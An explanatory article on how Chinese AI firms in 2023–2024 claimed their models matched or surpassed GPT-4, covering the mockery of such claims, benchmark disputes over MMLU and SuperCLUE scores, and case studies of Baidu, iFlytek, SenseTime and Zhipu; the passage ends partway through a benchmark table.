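# 对标GPT-4 ("benchmarked against GPT-4"): a Chinese AI launch claim and its mockery, 2023–2024

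## What 对标GPT-4 meant and why it was mocked

In 2023 and 2024, dozens of Chinese companies and research institutes released large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions and write prose and computer code. Many compared their models with GPT-4, which OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released in March 2023. The stock phrase was 对标GPT-4 (duìbiāo GPT-4), roughly "benchmarked against GPT-4". Bolder companies announced that their models were 全面超越GPT-4 (quánmiàn chāoyuè), "comprehensively surpassing GPT-4". Writers in the Chinese technology press were mocking the launches within weeks of the first one.

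### What the words commit a speaker to

The character 对 (duì) means to face something or line up with it, and 标 (biāo) is a mark or a standard. Together they are business jargon for choosing a rival and measuring oneself against it. A carmaker can 对标 Tesla while it is still planning a car. Chinese verbs have no tense, and this one does not imply a result, so a listener can take "our model 对标 GPT-4" to mean that the engineers are aiming at GPT-4's level, that the company is selling to the same customers, or that the model already performs as well, which is the only one of the three claims that a test could disprove.

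全面超越 is much harder to defend. 全面 means "on every side" and 超越 means "to pass beyond", so the claim is false if GPT-4 stays ahead in even one ability. Companies also made claims of intermediate strength. Fortune China's *百度发布最新版文心一言,自称与ChatGPT相比已经毫不逊色* (2023) reported that Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, called its Ernie 4.0 model 毫不逊色, "not in the least inferior" to GPT-4, when he presented it in October 2023. This is an outright claim of parity. In *"百模大战"抢滩智慧未来*, Gao Yang (郜阳, 2023) described the summer 2023 results of SenseTime, a company that had made its name in facial recognition, as 部分已十分接近GPT-4的水平, "in part already very close to GPT-4's level", where "in part" considerably limits the claim.

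In June 2023, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the antivirus company 360 Security Technology, presented a chatbot called 360 Zhinao 4.0. Lv Qian (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, quoted him in English as telling the audience that Chinese models were "already on a par with GPT-3.5" and were "chasing GPT-4 at a rate beyond imagination". Zhou claimed parity only with GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first ChatGPT, and described GPT-4 as a target. He was also talking about Chinese models in general, so he made no specific claim about his own product. Zhou distinguished the level reached from the target, but 对标GPT-4 can refer to either. The audience may take it to mean that a model has matched GPT-4, and the speaker, if challenged, can say that this was only the goal.

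### The hundred-model war

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot (文心一言), two days later. Alibaba opened Tongyi Qianwen to business testers on 7 April, SenseTime showed its SenseNova models on 10 April, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek followed with Spark on 6 May. By 28 May Chinese organisations had released 79 models with more than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to a national survey cited in Lin Zhijia's (林志佳, 2023) *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*. A year later the total had passed 300. Colville's *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, compares that total with a March 2024 estimate by government statisticians that only about 100 of the country's models were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

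The rush was called 百模大战, the "hundred-model war". The name differs by one character from 百团大战, the Hundred Regiments Offensive that Communist forces fought against the Japanese army in 1940. Gao compared the rush instead to the 千团大战, or "thousand-group war", among group-buying websites in the early days of the mobile internet. (团 can mean either a regiment or a group of shoppers.) That comparison is less flattering, since most of the group-buying sites failed. The entrepreneur behind one of the earliest printed uses of the new phrase, in March 2023, also expected many models to enter and only a few strong ones to survive. State media then took up the phrase as a sign of national vigour. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, Li, whose own company had been among the first to enter, complained that the war had wasted enormous amounts of computing power.

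Some model developers were frank about where they stood. In *ChatGLM*, a July 2023 slide presentation on Tsinghua University's model family of that name, Dong Yuxiao (东昱晓, 2023) said that GPT-4 had revealed a 代差 in Chinese research on large models. The word means a generation gap, like the one between two generations of fighter aircraft.

### Why everyone reached for the same yardstick

A company entering a field of 79 models had to tell outsiders how good its own was, but had no agreed measure. Large technology companies had once compared parameter counts. By mid-2023, Gao wrote, parameter count could no longer serve as the only measure, and no uniform standard had replaced it. Companies compared their models with GPT-4 instead because even people who could not read a technical report knew it was the best. GPT-4 remained the standard for a long time by the standards of the field. In July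 2024, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese developers vaunt their intelligence at technology exhibition* (2024) still described it as "the benchmark artificial intelligence model".

OpenAI did not officially offer its services in mainland China, and in the summer of 2024 it moved to limit unofficial access too. Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, reported that from 9 July the company would restrict Chinese access to its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. SenseTime used that week's conference to court the affected developers, and described its SenseNova 5.5 as on par with GPT-4 "in multiple capacities". Chinese buyers therefore had good reason to want a local equivalent of GPT-4, but no easy, authorised way to compare the two.

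Investors sometimes responded to the comparison too. SenseTime declared in April 2024 that its new chatbot equalled or beat GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's revised model of November 2023. ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* (2024) reported that SenseTime's share price rose from about 0.58 Hong Kong dollars on 19 April to 1.58 on 3 May, and that observers and company officials largely attributed the rise to the launch event. But Baidu's shares fell about 1.5% on the day Li claimed parity.

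Officials were a third audience. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen had all announced support for AI developers by July 2023, and a heading in Gao's article translates as "China must make its own large models". Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, told Gao that in head-to-head technological comparison China had to learn and also find ways to overtake. Colville quotes an unnamed AI entrepreneur who said that embracing AI was a topic at every industry summit, so a company without a model would look inactive.

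Companies that wanted to back the comparison with numbers used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for scoring models. Leaderboards publicly rank models by those scores. Many of the tests came from exams written for people, which gave them an obvious appeal in China, where school-leavers are sorted by exam. The Shanghai AI Laboratory released its InternLM model on the first day of the 2023 university entrance exam and reported that it had beaten ChatGPT on several Chinese exams, including the entrance exam. SenseTime based its "very close" claim on three benchmarks, among them C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test covering 52 subjects. But past exam papers and their answers circulate online, where developers gather training text. If test questions or close copies end up in that text, which is called contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

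### The jokes, and the complaints behind them

Signed and dated examples of the mockery are scarce, and they make fun of the launches more than of the phrase 对标GPT-4 itself. They come mostly from the spring and early summer of 2023, before the boldest claims about GPT-4. The mockery and the drier criticism that followed rest on three charges against the companies: that they offered no evidence, chose flattering comparisons, and trained their models on the tests.

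The best jokes were about the lack of evidence. On 10 April 2023, as Chinese shares linked to ChatGPT fell, SenseTime, the games company Kunlun and the start-up Baichuan all announced models. Xu Shiqi opened *Is the age of Large Language Models just arrived*, an English-language piece for the Shanghai news site Jiemian, by saying that the AI industry "has rarely been duller", and reported that "another mixed bag of vaguely surprising companies" had "launched" models. Xu put the inverted commas around "launched" in the original, casting doubt on the announcement itself.

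扬帆出海 (Yangfan Chuhai, a site for companies expanding abroad) made a similar point that spring by reviewing the models' names. Its writer described the launches as 你方唱罢我登场, "you finish singing and I take the stage", a line from the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* about people bustling on and off in pursuit of glory. The names were grand and bookish, and the writer joked that anyone who stumbled over them seemed about to be instantly "abandoned by the age", a stock threat of technology evangelists. Invitation codes, waiting lists and business-only tests had kept many people from trying the models, so the public had the names to judge instead.

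The sharpest version of the mockery is the headline of Lin's 23 June 2023 article for the technology news site TMTPost, "Building Models With PPT". PPT is PowerPoint, and in Chinese business slang it stands for a product that exists only on slides. Sceptics had earlier accused electric-car start-ups of PPT造车, "building cars with PPT", and Lin applied the insult to AI. According to the article, a listed company connected its systems to a model that a large internet firm boasted could produce a PowerPoint deck in three minutes, and the result was a "crash upon connection". Lin heard this from an unnamed insider, so it is closer to gossip than proof. Two other details in the article are stronger evidence. SenseTime had recently disclosed only ten or so customers for its large models, and an AI entrepreneur told a forum in Shanghai that the dozen or so language models of the previous months were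 much alike and not yet fit to sell.

Such scepticism also came from people who were not joking. In December 2023, two months after Baidu claimed parity, Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua, told a Global Times conference that China's top models had reached the level of GPT-3.5 and were narrowing the gap with GPT-4. Global Times was not a hostile venue, and its article *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023) reported the remark as good news.

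Flattering comparisons are harder to joke about because they take some explaining. The simplest method is to choose a question that the rival model gets wrong. Lin recalls an iFlytek press conference at which ChatGPT, asked what drug treats closed-angle glaucoma, answered atropine. The correct answer is pilocarpine, but one mistake is little evidence of how two models compare over a thousand questions. SenseTime's publicity in 2024 featured a riddle about a girl who drinks half of a cup of coffee, tops it up with water, drinks half again, tops it up again and then finishes the cup. The riddle is whether she has drunk more coffee or more water, and the answer is one cup of each. ChinaTalk's testers confirmed that SenseTime's model solved it and that GPT-4 and Claude 3, from the American company Anthropic, did not. When they reworded the riddle slightly, Claude 3 got it right and the GPT models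 sometimes did.

A company can also choose the language of the test or the version of the rival model. In *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, a Taiwanese technology site poked fun at Chinese firms for constantly comparing themselves with GPT. After a year of boasting that they had almost caught up, it said, they had now "officially" surpassed it. The site was writing about SenseTime's win on SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation's ranking. It pointed out that the sample questions were all in simplified Chinese and that the GPT-4 Turbo in the comparison was not the latest version. Language also mattered when Tsinghua researchers tested 14 models in 2024. Foreign models led in most abilities, while Chinese ones did better on Chinese-language tasks, the South China Morning Post reported in *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*.

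Headline writers then dropped the remaining qualifications. Cheng (2024), an article for China Daily, was titled *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4*, but it reported only that the start-up 01.AI said its model was ahead in reasoning and five other aspects on several benchmarks. *首次击败GPT-4?* (2023), from the AI news outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), went further and used the verb 吊打 for a small model's performance against ChatGPT. The verb means to string someone up and beat them, and gamers use it for a one-sided win. 新智元 meant it as praise, though it sounds like parody in translation. The model came from the Xwin-LM family, whose largest member had taken first place on a leaderboard by winning 95.57% of its comparisons with Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Its win rate against GPT-4 itself was 60.61%. Another boast of the period, 遥遥领先 or "far ahead", was a catchphrase of the Huawei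 executive Richard Yu and had become a popular internet joke by the autumn of 2023. Fortune China still used it in earnest to describe Baidu that October.

This was not unique to China. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it advertised a score obtained by running Gemini on each question up to 32 times and looking for a consensus answer. It showed this next to a GPT-4 score obtained with a less generous procedure.

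Chinese has a word for training on the tests, 刷榜 (shuābǎng). 榜 is a ranking and 刷 means to brush or swipe repeatedly, and people used the term for pumping up songs and apps in the charts before they applied it to AI. It covers more than contamination. A developer who has never seen the test questions can still drill a model on similar ones, or release whichever trial version scored best. Li himself later criticised the leaderboard race, and researchers have since looked for contamination directly. Jokes about training on the tests that can be traced to a named source and a date are the rarest of all. The closest example is a mild one from 2025, when ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing AI models, advertised a live broadcast about a coding benchmark by asking whether AI can really program or can only 背题, "memorise the questions". The question was about AI in general and accused no particular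 company.

### The phrase after GPT-4

Companies kept using the formula despite the mockery. In January 2025 Alibaba announced its Qwen 2.5-Max model with the claim that it surpassed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, almost across the board. This was the 全面超越 claim again, qualified by "almost". Alibaba's shares rose by nearly two per cent, according to the news site Futurism. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was already comparing its work with a newer OpenAI model. The week before, it had presented a model that reportedly outperformed o1, which was built to reason at length before answering, on certain benchmarks.

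## Baidu and iFlytek: claims made on stage

At a launch event on 17 October 2023, Baidu announced that it had caught up with GPT-4. iFlytek admitted at its own event on 24 October that it was still behind, and promised a model benchmarked against GPT-4 by the middle of 2024.

### Ernie 4.0

Robin Li presented Ernie 4.0 in a former steel mill in Beijing. In *Baidu says its AI is in the same league as GPT-4*, Toh quotes him as saying that the new chatbot "is not inferior in any aspect to GPT-4". Pan (2023), in *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie now matches OpenAI's GPT-4*, quotes him as saying that its "generalised abilities are by no means inferior". Toh's version is the stronger claim, because it is false if GPT-4 does even one thing better, while Pan's allows Ernie to be weaker in some areas if the two models are about equal overall. The Chinese wording in Fortune China, 毫不逊色, doesn't show which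 translation is more accurate, because that article is itself translated from English.

Li then had the model make a car commercial within minutes, solve maths problems, take questions about buying property and develop the plot of a martial arts novel. Bloomberg's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) contrasted this live session with his March launch of the first Ernie Bot, which used a scripted video. The live demonstration was an improvement, since a recording can hide failed attempts. But Li chose the questions, and a good plot for a martial arts novel doesn't show how the model compares with GPT-4.

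Baidu gave few numbers. TechNode (2023) reported that the company did not disclose how many parameters the model had. Baidu said that memory had improved twice as much as understanding, and reasoning three times as much, but did not explain what it was comparing the new model with. None of the launch coverage by CNN, Bloomberg, Reuters and TechNode reported a benchmark comparison with GPT-4. The omission is odd because four months earlier, in June, Baidu had cited a state newspaper's test to claim that an older Ernie beat GPT-4 at several Chinese-language tasks.

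Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CNN that Baidu was the first Chinese vendor to claim its model matched GPT-4. He was "cautiously optimistic" but wanted more benchmarking evidence. Lu Yanxia, of the consultancy IDC, told Reuters that the launch lacked major highlights compared with the previous version, but expected improvements to show once people used the model (Mo and Baptista, 2023, *China's Baidu unveils new Ernie AI version to rival GPT-4*). Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 1.32% in the morning while the Hang Seng index rose 0.7%, and Quartz put the day's fall at 1.7%. The market as a whole does not explain the drop, but the drop is too small to treat as investors' judgment of the model.

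Over the next seven months, outsiders made the comparison that Baidu had left out, and mostly put Ernie 4.0 a little behind. CNN tried both chatbots in December, each in its stronger language. According to The Business Standard's *CNN asked GPT-4 and Chinese rival ERNIE the same questions*, Ernie was better on current events, because GPT-4's information stopped in April 2023. Both handled simple office jobs well, but Ernie avoided discussing Chinese politics. Dai, who had by then evaluated the new Ernie, saw significant advances but judged it "still inferior compared to GPT-4". In January 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory scored Ernie 4.0 just below GPT-4 Turbo. Liu (2024) reported in *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* that Chinese models were competitive in language and knowledge but lagged in complex reasoning.

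The SuperCLUE benchmark should have favored Baidu, since its questions are in Chinese. GPT-4 led in February 2024, "closely followed" by Ernie, according to Table.Media's *Chinese AI companies quickly become better at language processing* (2024). In the April edition, GPT-4 Turbo was more than four points ahead of Ernie 4.0. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, which translated the results, called the gap significant, and in May ChinaTalk wrote that Baidu's model "significantly trails GPT-4". The April edition covered 32 models and 2,194 questions, and four AI models marked the answers on a scale of one to five. One of them, GPT-4 Turbo, may have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own. SuperCLUE's staff checked the marking of 100 questions by hand and put its reliability at 93.8%.

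None of this quite tests Li's claim. He was talking about the GPT-4 of October 2023, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo the following month. CNN asked Baidu how Ernie compared with the newer model and got no reply. Dai's December verdict bears most directly on the original claim, but it is one analyst's opinion. Ernie 4.0 was probably close to GPT-4 in Chinese, but Baidu had published nothing that justified Li's phrase "in any aspect". HKU Business School's *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* ranked Ernie 4.0 first in Chinese but found GPT-4 Turbo clearly ahead in English.

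In March 2024 Li made a narrower claim on state television, that Ernie 4.0 beat GPT-4 at Chinese-language tasks. He gave the example of *qinyuanchun*, a strict verse form of 114 characters that he said confused other models. The South China Morning Post reported that Baidu's repeated claims to match or surpass OpenAI had by then drawn criticism from users online. Li replied that he was not angry with people who saw large gaps between Ernie and GPT, and hoped to "change these views" within a year.

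### Li's case against rankings

A month after launching Ernie 4.0, Li called building AI models an "enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023). Baidu already had its model, so it stood to gain if others didn't build their own.

He went further in a talk to Baidu employees that the news site Sina Technology obtained and published on 11 September 2024. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) carries an English text. Asked whether large models had become much the same, Li disagreed. He said every new model is released with a comparison to GPT-4o that shows its scores as almost as high, or higher in places, but that this did not prove the gap with OpenAI's most advanced models had narrowed. He added that models also differ in cost and speed, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure, and that developers who want a high ranking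 try to guess what the test will contain and work on techniques for getting those answers right.

Li called this overfitting to the test set, meaning that a model follows its sample so closely that it does badly on anything new. Scores can therefore look very close, he said, when "there is still a significant gap in actual applications". He told the staff, "I do not allow our technical staff to compete for rankings." This is the same complaint as the one about 刷榜, although Baidu had itself claimed parity.

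In the transcript of the talk, Li predicts that the differences between models in general will grow. He expects companies that can invest for a decade to pull away from the rest, and he presumably counted Baidu among those companies. *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* (Sun, 2024), an English report of the talk, gives a gloomier version in which he predicts that Chinese models will fall further behind OpenAI's.

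The speech does not flatly contradict what Li had said on stage. He had offered no scores in 2023, so his later criticism of scores did not weaken the evidence for his claim. He was also discussing a newer OpenAI model, and he never said in the talk that Ernie 4.0 had been inferior to GPT-4. But he was holding other companies to a standard that his own claim had not met. If performance in real use is what matters, Baidu needed to show Ernie matching GPT-4 across many tasks chosen by someone else, and an hour of demonstrations falls far short of that. By September 2024 he also had reasons to play down rankings. Ernie 4.0 had trailed on the best-known Chinese ranking, and in the same talk he argued at length that free open-source models could not compete commercially with paid models like Baidu's.

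Baidu continued to cite benchmark scores. It later advertised that a compact Ernie 4.5 model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5 at reading charts, by 87.1% to 78.2% on the ChartQA benchmark.

### iFlytek sets a date

iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, was more careful at first. On 24 October 2023 he presented Spark 3.0 in Hefei, the company's home city, and compared it with ChatGPT in its older GPT-3.5 version. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model "Spark 3.0"* reported the claim that Spark would "fully benchmark ChatGPT", surpassing it in Chinese and equalling it in English. The company acknowledged a gap to GPT-4 and planned to release a model benchmarked against it in the first half of 2024. The date could be checked, but "benchmarked against" left the goal loose.

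Liu did cite an outside judge for the comparison with ChatGPT, the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research, which is affiliated with a research centre under China's cabinet, according to China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023). He also listed the seven abilities by which iFlytek rated its model: text generation, language understanding, knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics, coding and multimodal ability (handling images or sound as well as text).

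iFlytek's shares fell 9.97% that day. It would be easy to read this as a judgement on Spark, but Pandaily thought the likeliest cause was a scandal over the company's tutoring devices. Parents had complained that the devices contained material that went against "mainstream values". The company had also reported a fall of more than 80% in its third-quarter net profit.

### Spark 3.5 and the 91%

Spark 3.5 followed on 30 January 2024. iFlytek claimed that the model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo on measures including language understanding and mathematics, and that its multimodal understanding had reached 91% of the level of OpenAI's best model. TechNode noted that the company did not specify its judging criteria or which kinds of input it had tested.

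Without that information, the 91% has no definite meaning. It most naturally refers to a ratio of test scores. If GPT-4 Turbo gets 80 questions out of 100 right, a model at 91% of its level gets about 73 right and makes roughly a third more mistakes. If the test is easier and GPT-4 Turbo gets 95, the other model gets about 86 and makes nearly three times as many mistakes. On a test with four options per question, a program that guesses at random scores 25, so by this measure it would have 31% of the ability of a model that scores 80.

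A percentage is more useful when it is based on a named test. In HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, for example, a later Spark model scored 68 and GPT-4o scored 84, so Spark's score was 81% of GPT-4o's.

The claim also grew as news outlets repeated it. Gong's (2024) *iFlytek's upgraded AI model 'better than GPT-4 Turbo' in 3 areas*, published by the state broadcaster CGTN, listed only three wins over GPT-4 Turbo, in mathematics, language understanding and voice interaction. It attributed a further comparison, on speech recognition in 37 languages, to iFlytek's own testing. *AI model boasting GPT-4-like capabilities makes debut*, from the Shanghai news site Shine, put Spark ahead in language and mathematics but behind in coding and multimodal abilities, at "over 90 percent of the GPT-4 level". Live Science's *New Chinese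 AI model 'better than industry leader' in key metrics* then cited Shine for a win in coding, and reported Liu as saying that Spark was also marginally better at multimodal tasks.

| Report of Spark 3.5 | Rival | Language and maths | Coding | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | GPT-4 Turbo | ahead | not mentioned | 91% |
| Gong | GPT-4 Turbo | ahead | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Shine | GPT-4 | ahead | over 90% | over 90% |
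| Live Science | GPT-4 Turbo | ahead | ahead | marginally ahead |

Live Science, a Western science site, had reported two admitted weaknesses as victories. The mistake was probably innocent, and it is hard to blame iFlytek for it. Live Science also warned readers that there is no standard method for comparing language models. Investors in Shenzhen seem to have liked iFlytek's original claims. The company's shares rose 1.81% on the day, while the city's main index fell 2.4%.

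### Spark 4.0 and the moving target

iFlytek launched Spark 4.0 on 27 June 2024, three days before its deadline. It claimed to beat GPT-4 Turbo in five of its seven abilities and admitted to trailing in coding and multimodal tasks, Dong reported for TechNode. How much of the admission reached readers depended on where they looked. Ma (2024), in *iFlytek unveils upgraded LLM that 'outperforms GPT-4 Turbo'*, listed the five wins for China Daily and left out the two losses. Ma also reported first place in eight international benchmarks. On the same day Alibaba could point to a ranking by an outside body, because the American model-sharing site Hugging Face had placed its Qwen-2 first among the world's open-source models.

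By its own scoring, iFlytek had roughly kept its promise. It compared Spark with GPT-4 Turbo, which was newer than the GPT-4 that OpenAI was offering when Liu set the date. Caixin's *Iflytek Challenges OpenAI With New Version* (2024) called GPT-4 Turbo OpenAI's "current top model", but OpenAI had released the newer GPT-4o in May, as China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) recorded. The choice of model made little difference on ordinary text benchmarks, since ChinaTalk found GPT-4o's results relatively similar to GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4o's main novelty was that it worked across text, voice and images. Multimodal ability was one of the two areas where Spark was already behind GPT-4 Turbo, and voice was iFlytek's own speciality.

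Liu told the launch audience that the gap would "widen again" once GPT-5 appeared, possibly to more than a year, because OpenAI would be training a larger model for longer and on more data. He asked people to recognise China's overall lag "in a scientific and rational way" while keeping the confidence to catch up. The admission was unusual in a speech announcing five victories over an American rival, and it suggests that iFlytek doesn't fit the caricature of the boastful Chinese AI company.

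iFlytek also wanted credit for how it had trained its models. American export controls kept the most advanced Nvidia chips out of its reach, so it had built a computing platform called Feixing No. 1 with Huawei, using Huawei's Ascend technology. Spark 3.5 spent more than 90 days in training there, and the company called it the first foundation model trained on a domestic platform. Liu told the January launch that this allowed Chinese AI to develop without "external influences and challenges". By June OpenAI was planning to block access from China, and he argued that only an independent ecosystem could secure the industry's future. For a Chinese hospital or school worried about losing its supplier, a slightly weaker model on Chinese hardware could be the better purchase. It also makes near-parity a greater engineering feat, if iFlytek had reached it. But the choice of chips has no bearing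 on whether Spark answered questions as well as GPT-4 Turbo did.

GPT-4 Turbo soon stopped being much of a standard for comparison, and a company that takes eight months to match a named rival may find that doing so is no longer notable. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* shows that the model ranked first of 47 on the research group's index of combined benchmark results when OpenAI released that version. By 2026 it ranked 177th of 248.

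iFlytek kept choosing new rivals. In January 2025 it announced that an upgraded Spark 4.0 Turbo was 全面对标, "comprehensively benchmarked against", the latest GPT-4o, according to the Chinese technology site ijiwei. By April it was comparing a reasoning model, Spark X1, with OpenAI's o1 and with R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It said that X1 rivalled both despite being smaller, and again stressed the Chinese hardware, China Daily (2025) reported. The claims for Spark 4.0 Turbo did become more specific. An article from China Daily (2025) that May gave it the lead over GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in nine of 14 tests, which at least concedes the other five.

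## SenseTime, Zhipu and 01.AI: claims made with benchmark tables

SenseTime launched its SenseNova 5.0 models in Shanghai on 23 April 2024 and, unlike Baidu, published its scores next to OpenAI's. The start-up Zhipu AI had done the same in January, and 01.AI, another start-up, did so in May. Outsiders could check these numbers, and they checked SenseTime's within weeks.

### SenseTime's claim in two languages

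SenseChat V5 was the language model in the SenseNova family. In February, SenseTime had said the previous version was comparable to GPT-4 overall. In April, it compared V5 with GPT-4 Turbo instead.

SenseTime's launch statement, *率先完成“云、端、边”全栈布局!大模型性能对标GPT-4 Turbo,商汤“日日新SenseNova 5.0”全面升级* (2024), has a Chinese text followed by an English one. The English text translates 对标GPT-4 Turbo in the title as "on Par with GPT-4 Turbo", but translates 对标 in a later subheading as "outperforms". Both texts also make a narrower claim, that the model matched or surpassed GPT-4 Turbo in "mainstream objective assessments". The next day the company had to explain itself to the Hong Kong stock exchange, and its *Business Update on the Launch of SenseNova 5.0* (2024) describes performance as only "generally comparable to GPT-4 Turbo". This version is the easiest to defend, and a listed company has good reason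 to be careful in a filing.

SenseTime had to make the filing because its shares had jumped. They rose by as much as 36% on 24 April, the most in over two years, according to Caixin Global's *SenseTime Halts Trading in Hong Kong After 36% Stock Surge* (2024), and the company suspended trading at 11.15 that morning. The price then stood at 0.80 Hong Kong dollars, up 31.1% (Liu, 2024, *SenseTime Leaps After Chinese AI Firm Releases Updated LLM*). When trading resumed the next day, the shares rose by as much as another 20% but closed only 3.8% up (Yicai Global, *SenseTime Jumps After Chinese AI Startup Debuts New Version of AI Model*). The board told the exchange that it knew of no reason for the rise apart from the launch. But the shares had lost 84% of their value in the previous year, and ChinaTalk mentions an article from early April, before the launch, that called them undervalued.

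### The MMLU scores

SenseTime's table included MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in English on 57 academic subjects. SenseTime reported a score of 84.76 for SenseChat V5 and 83.61 for GPT-4 Turbo. ChinaTalk noticed that OpenAI's technical report had given the original GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo's predecessor, a score of 86.4, which is 1.64 points higher than SenseChat's. Both companies had used the "5-shot" form of the test, in which the model sees five solved examples before each question.

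SenseTime replied that it had used the open-source code of OpenCompass, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation project, and ChinaTalk confirmed that GPT-4 Turbo scores 83.61 there. ChinaTalk saw no reason to think SenseTime had faked anything. The reply is reasonable, because scores from the same procedure are comparable even if one model has scored higher elsewhere. Comparing SenseTime's 84.76 with OpenAI's 86.4 mixes two procedures.

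But SenseChat's lead was small compared with the difference that testing procedure can make. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan notes in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that OpenAI later published a score of 86.5 for GPT-4 Turbo. That is 2.89 points above the OpenCompass figure, or about 460 questions out of 16,000, while SenseChat's lead was about 180 questions.

The two scores may differ partly because they come from different versions of GPT-4 Turbo, a name shared by releases from November 2023, January 2024 and 9 April 2024. Chan points out that companies keep training their models after launch, sometimes with little notice, so even researchers at rival laboratories struggle to choose the right version for comparison.

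Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. A model usually does better when asked to reason step by step before it answers. Chan gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 88.7 on MMLU with such reasoning and 87.2 without it. That 1.5-point difference is larger than SenseChat's lead.

A program then has to mark the answers. If a model writes a sentence explaining why the second option is correct, a strict program that looks for a single letter marks it wrong, while a more lenient one accepts it as B. If the program had misread 184 of GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers and none of SenseChat's, that would account for the whole lead. Nothing suggests that this happened. Still, a developer that uses the same code throughout a project can adjust its model's answers to suit that code, and OpenAI had no reason to do this for OpenCompass. The lead would be more convincing if it had held with a different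 prompt and marking program.

### SuperCLUE and five days of chatting

SenseChat V5 was missing from SuperCLUE's April ranking. SenseTime told ChinaTalk this was because submissions had closed before the launch. SuperCLUE tested it afterwards and gave it 80.03 points, against 79.13 for the January release of GPT-4 Turbo. This was a real advance on April, when Ernie 4.0 was more than four points behind GPT-4 Turbo. But SenseChat was clearly weaker than GPT-4 at coding, where it also scored below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and about level with Llama 3 70B, a free model from Meta. The overall score therefore supported a claim that SenseChat had narrowly surpassed GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese, but not the stronger claim of 全面超越 ("surpassing across the board").

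SuperCLUE also tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's website, where it scored only 75.32. The scores for the two ways of accessing OpenAI's models differed by nearly four points, more than four times SenseChat's winning margin.

ChinaTalk tested the chatbot on its public web page between 2 and 6 May. The testers could not verify which model was behind the page and described their method as "not very rigorous". The page did not accept questions in English, so nobody could use it to check the MMLU score. SenseTime said that the model could handle English but that the company had not yet released this ability. The page limited questions to about 2,000 Chinese characters, although SenseTime advertised a model that could handle 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. When the chatbot was asked for some basic history of the Cultural Revolution, it replied that it did not know and closed the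 conversation.

In mathematics the testers compared SenseChat with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. SenseChat made fewer random errors than some of the others, but there was no problem that only it could solve. All the models failed a puzzle about a row of a hundred light bulbs, in which each switch flips its own bulb and the bulbs on either side. Only bulbs 1, 2, 3, 99 and 100 are on. Pressing switches 2 and 100 turns everything off, but the models wrote pages of unnecessary working and got it wrong. ChinaTalk concluded that SenseChat's reasoning was "at least close to GPT-4 or Claude-3", and that Chinese office workers might still prefer Kimi, which could search the web and speak English. A handful of prompts can't establish a ranking, but these results fit the stock exchange filing better than the claim "outperforms".

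SenseTime used the formula again a year later, with newer rivals. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SenseTime unveils large model SenseNova V6* (2025), the new model's multimodal reasoning ranked first in China "when benchmarked against GPT-o1", and it beat GPT-4o at data analysis. Its video abilities were "benchmarked against Gemini 2.5 Turbo", although Google called its Gemini 2.5 models Pro and Flash. In the HKU Business School reasoning test where a Spark model scored 68, the thinking version of SenseChat V6 scored 80, behind GPT-4o, and the thinking version of GPT-5 scored 91.

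### Zhipu's percentages

Zhipu, a Beijing company founded in 2019, develops its GLM models with Tsinghua University. It presented GLM-4 on 16 January 2024. Ma (2024), in *Chinese startup Zhipu AI unveils a new large language model*, reported that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the model was "approaching the capabilities of GPT-4", a modest claim for the period. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Launches Domestic Large Model GLM-4 to Rival OpenAI* stated it more strongly, reporting that the company claimed performance that "parallels GPT-4".

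The slides from the launch, Zhipu AI's *智谱AI技术开放日* (2024), include the scores below. Zhipu calculated the last column, which gives GLM-4's score as a percentage of GPT-4's.

| Test | GLM-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Zhipu's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 81.5 | 86.4 | not given | 94% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.6 | 92.0 | not given | 95% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 47.9 | 52.9 | not given | 91% |
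| BBH (varied reasoning) | 82.3 | 83.1 | not given | 99% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.4 | 95.3 | not given | 90% |
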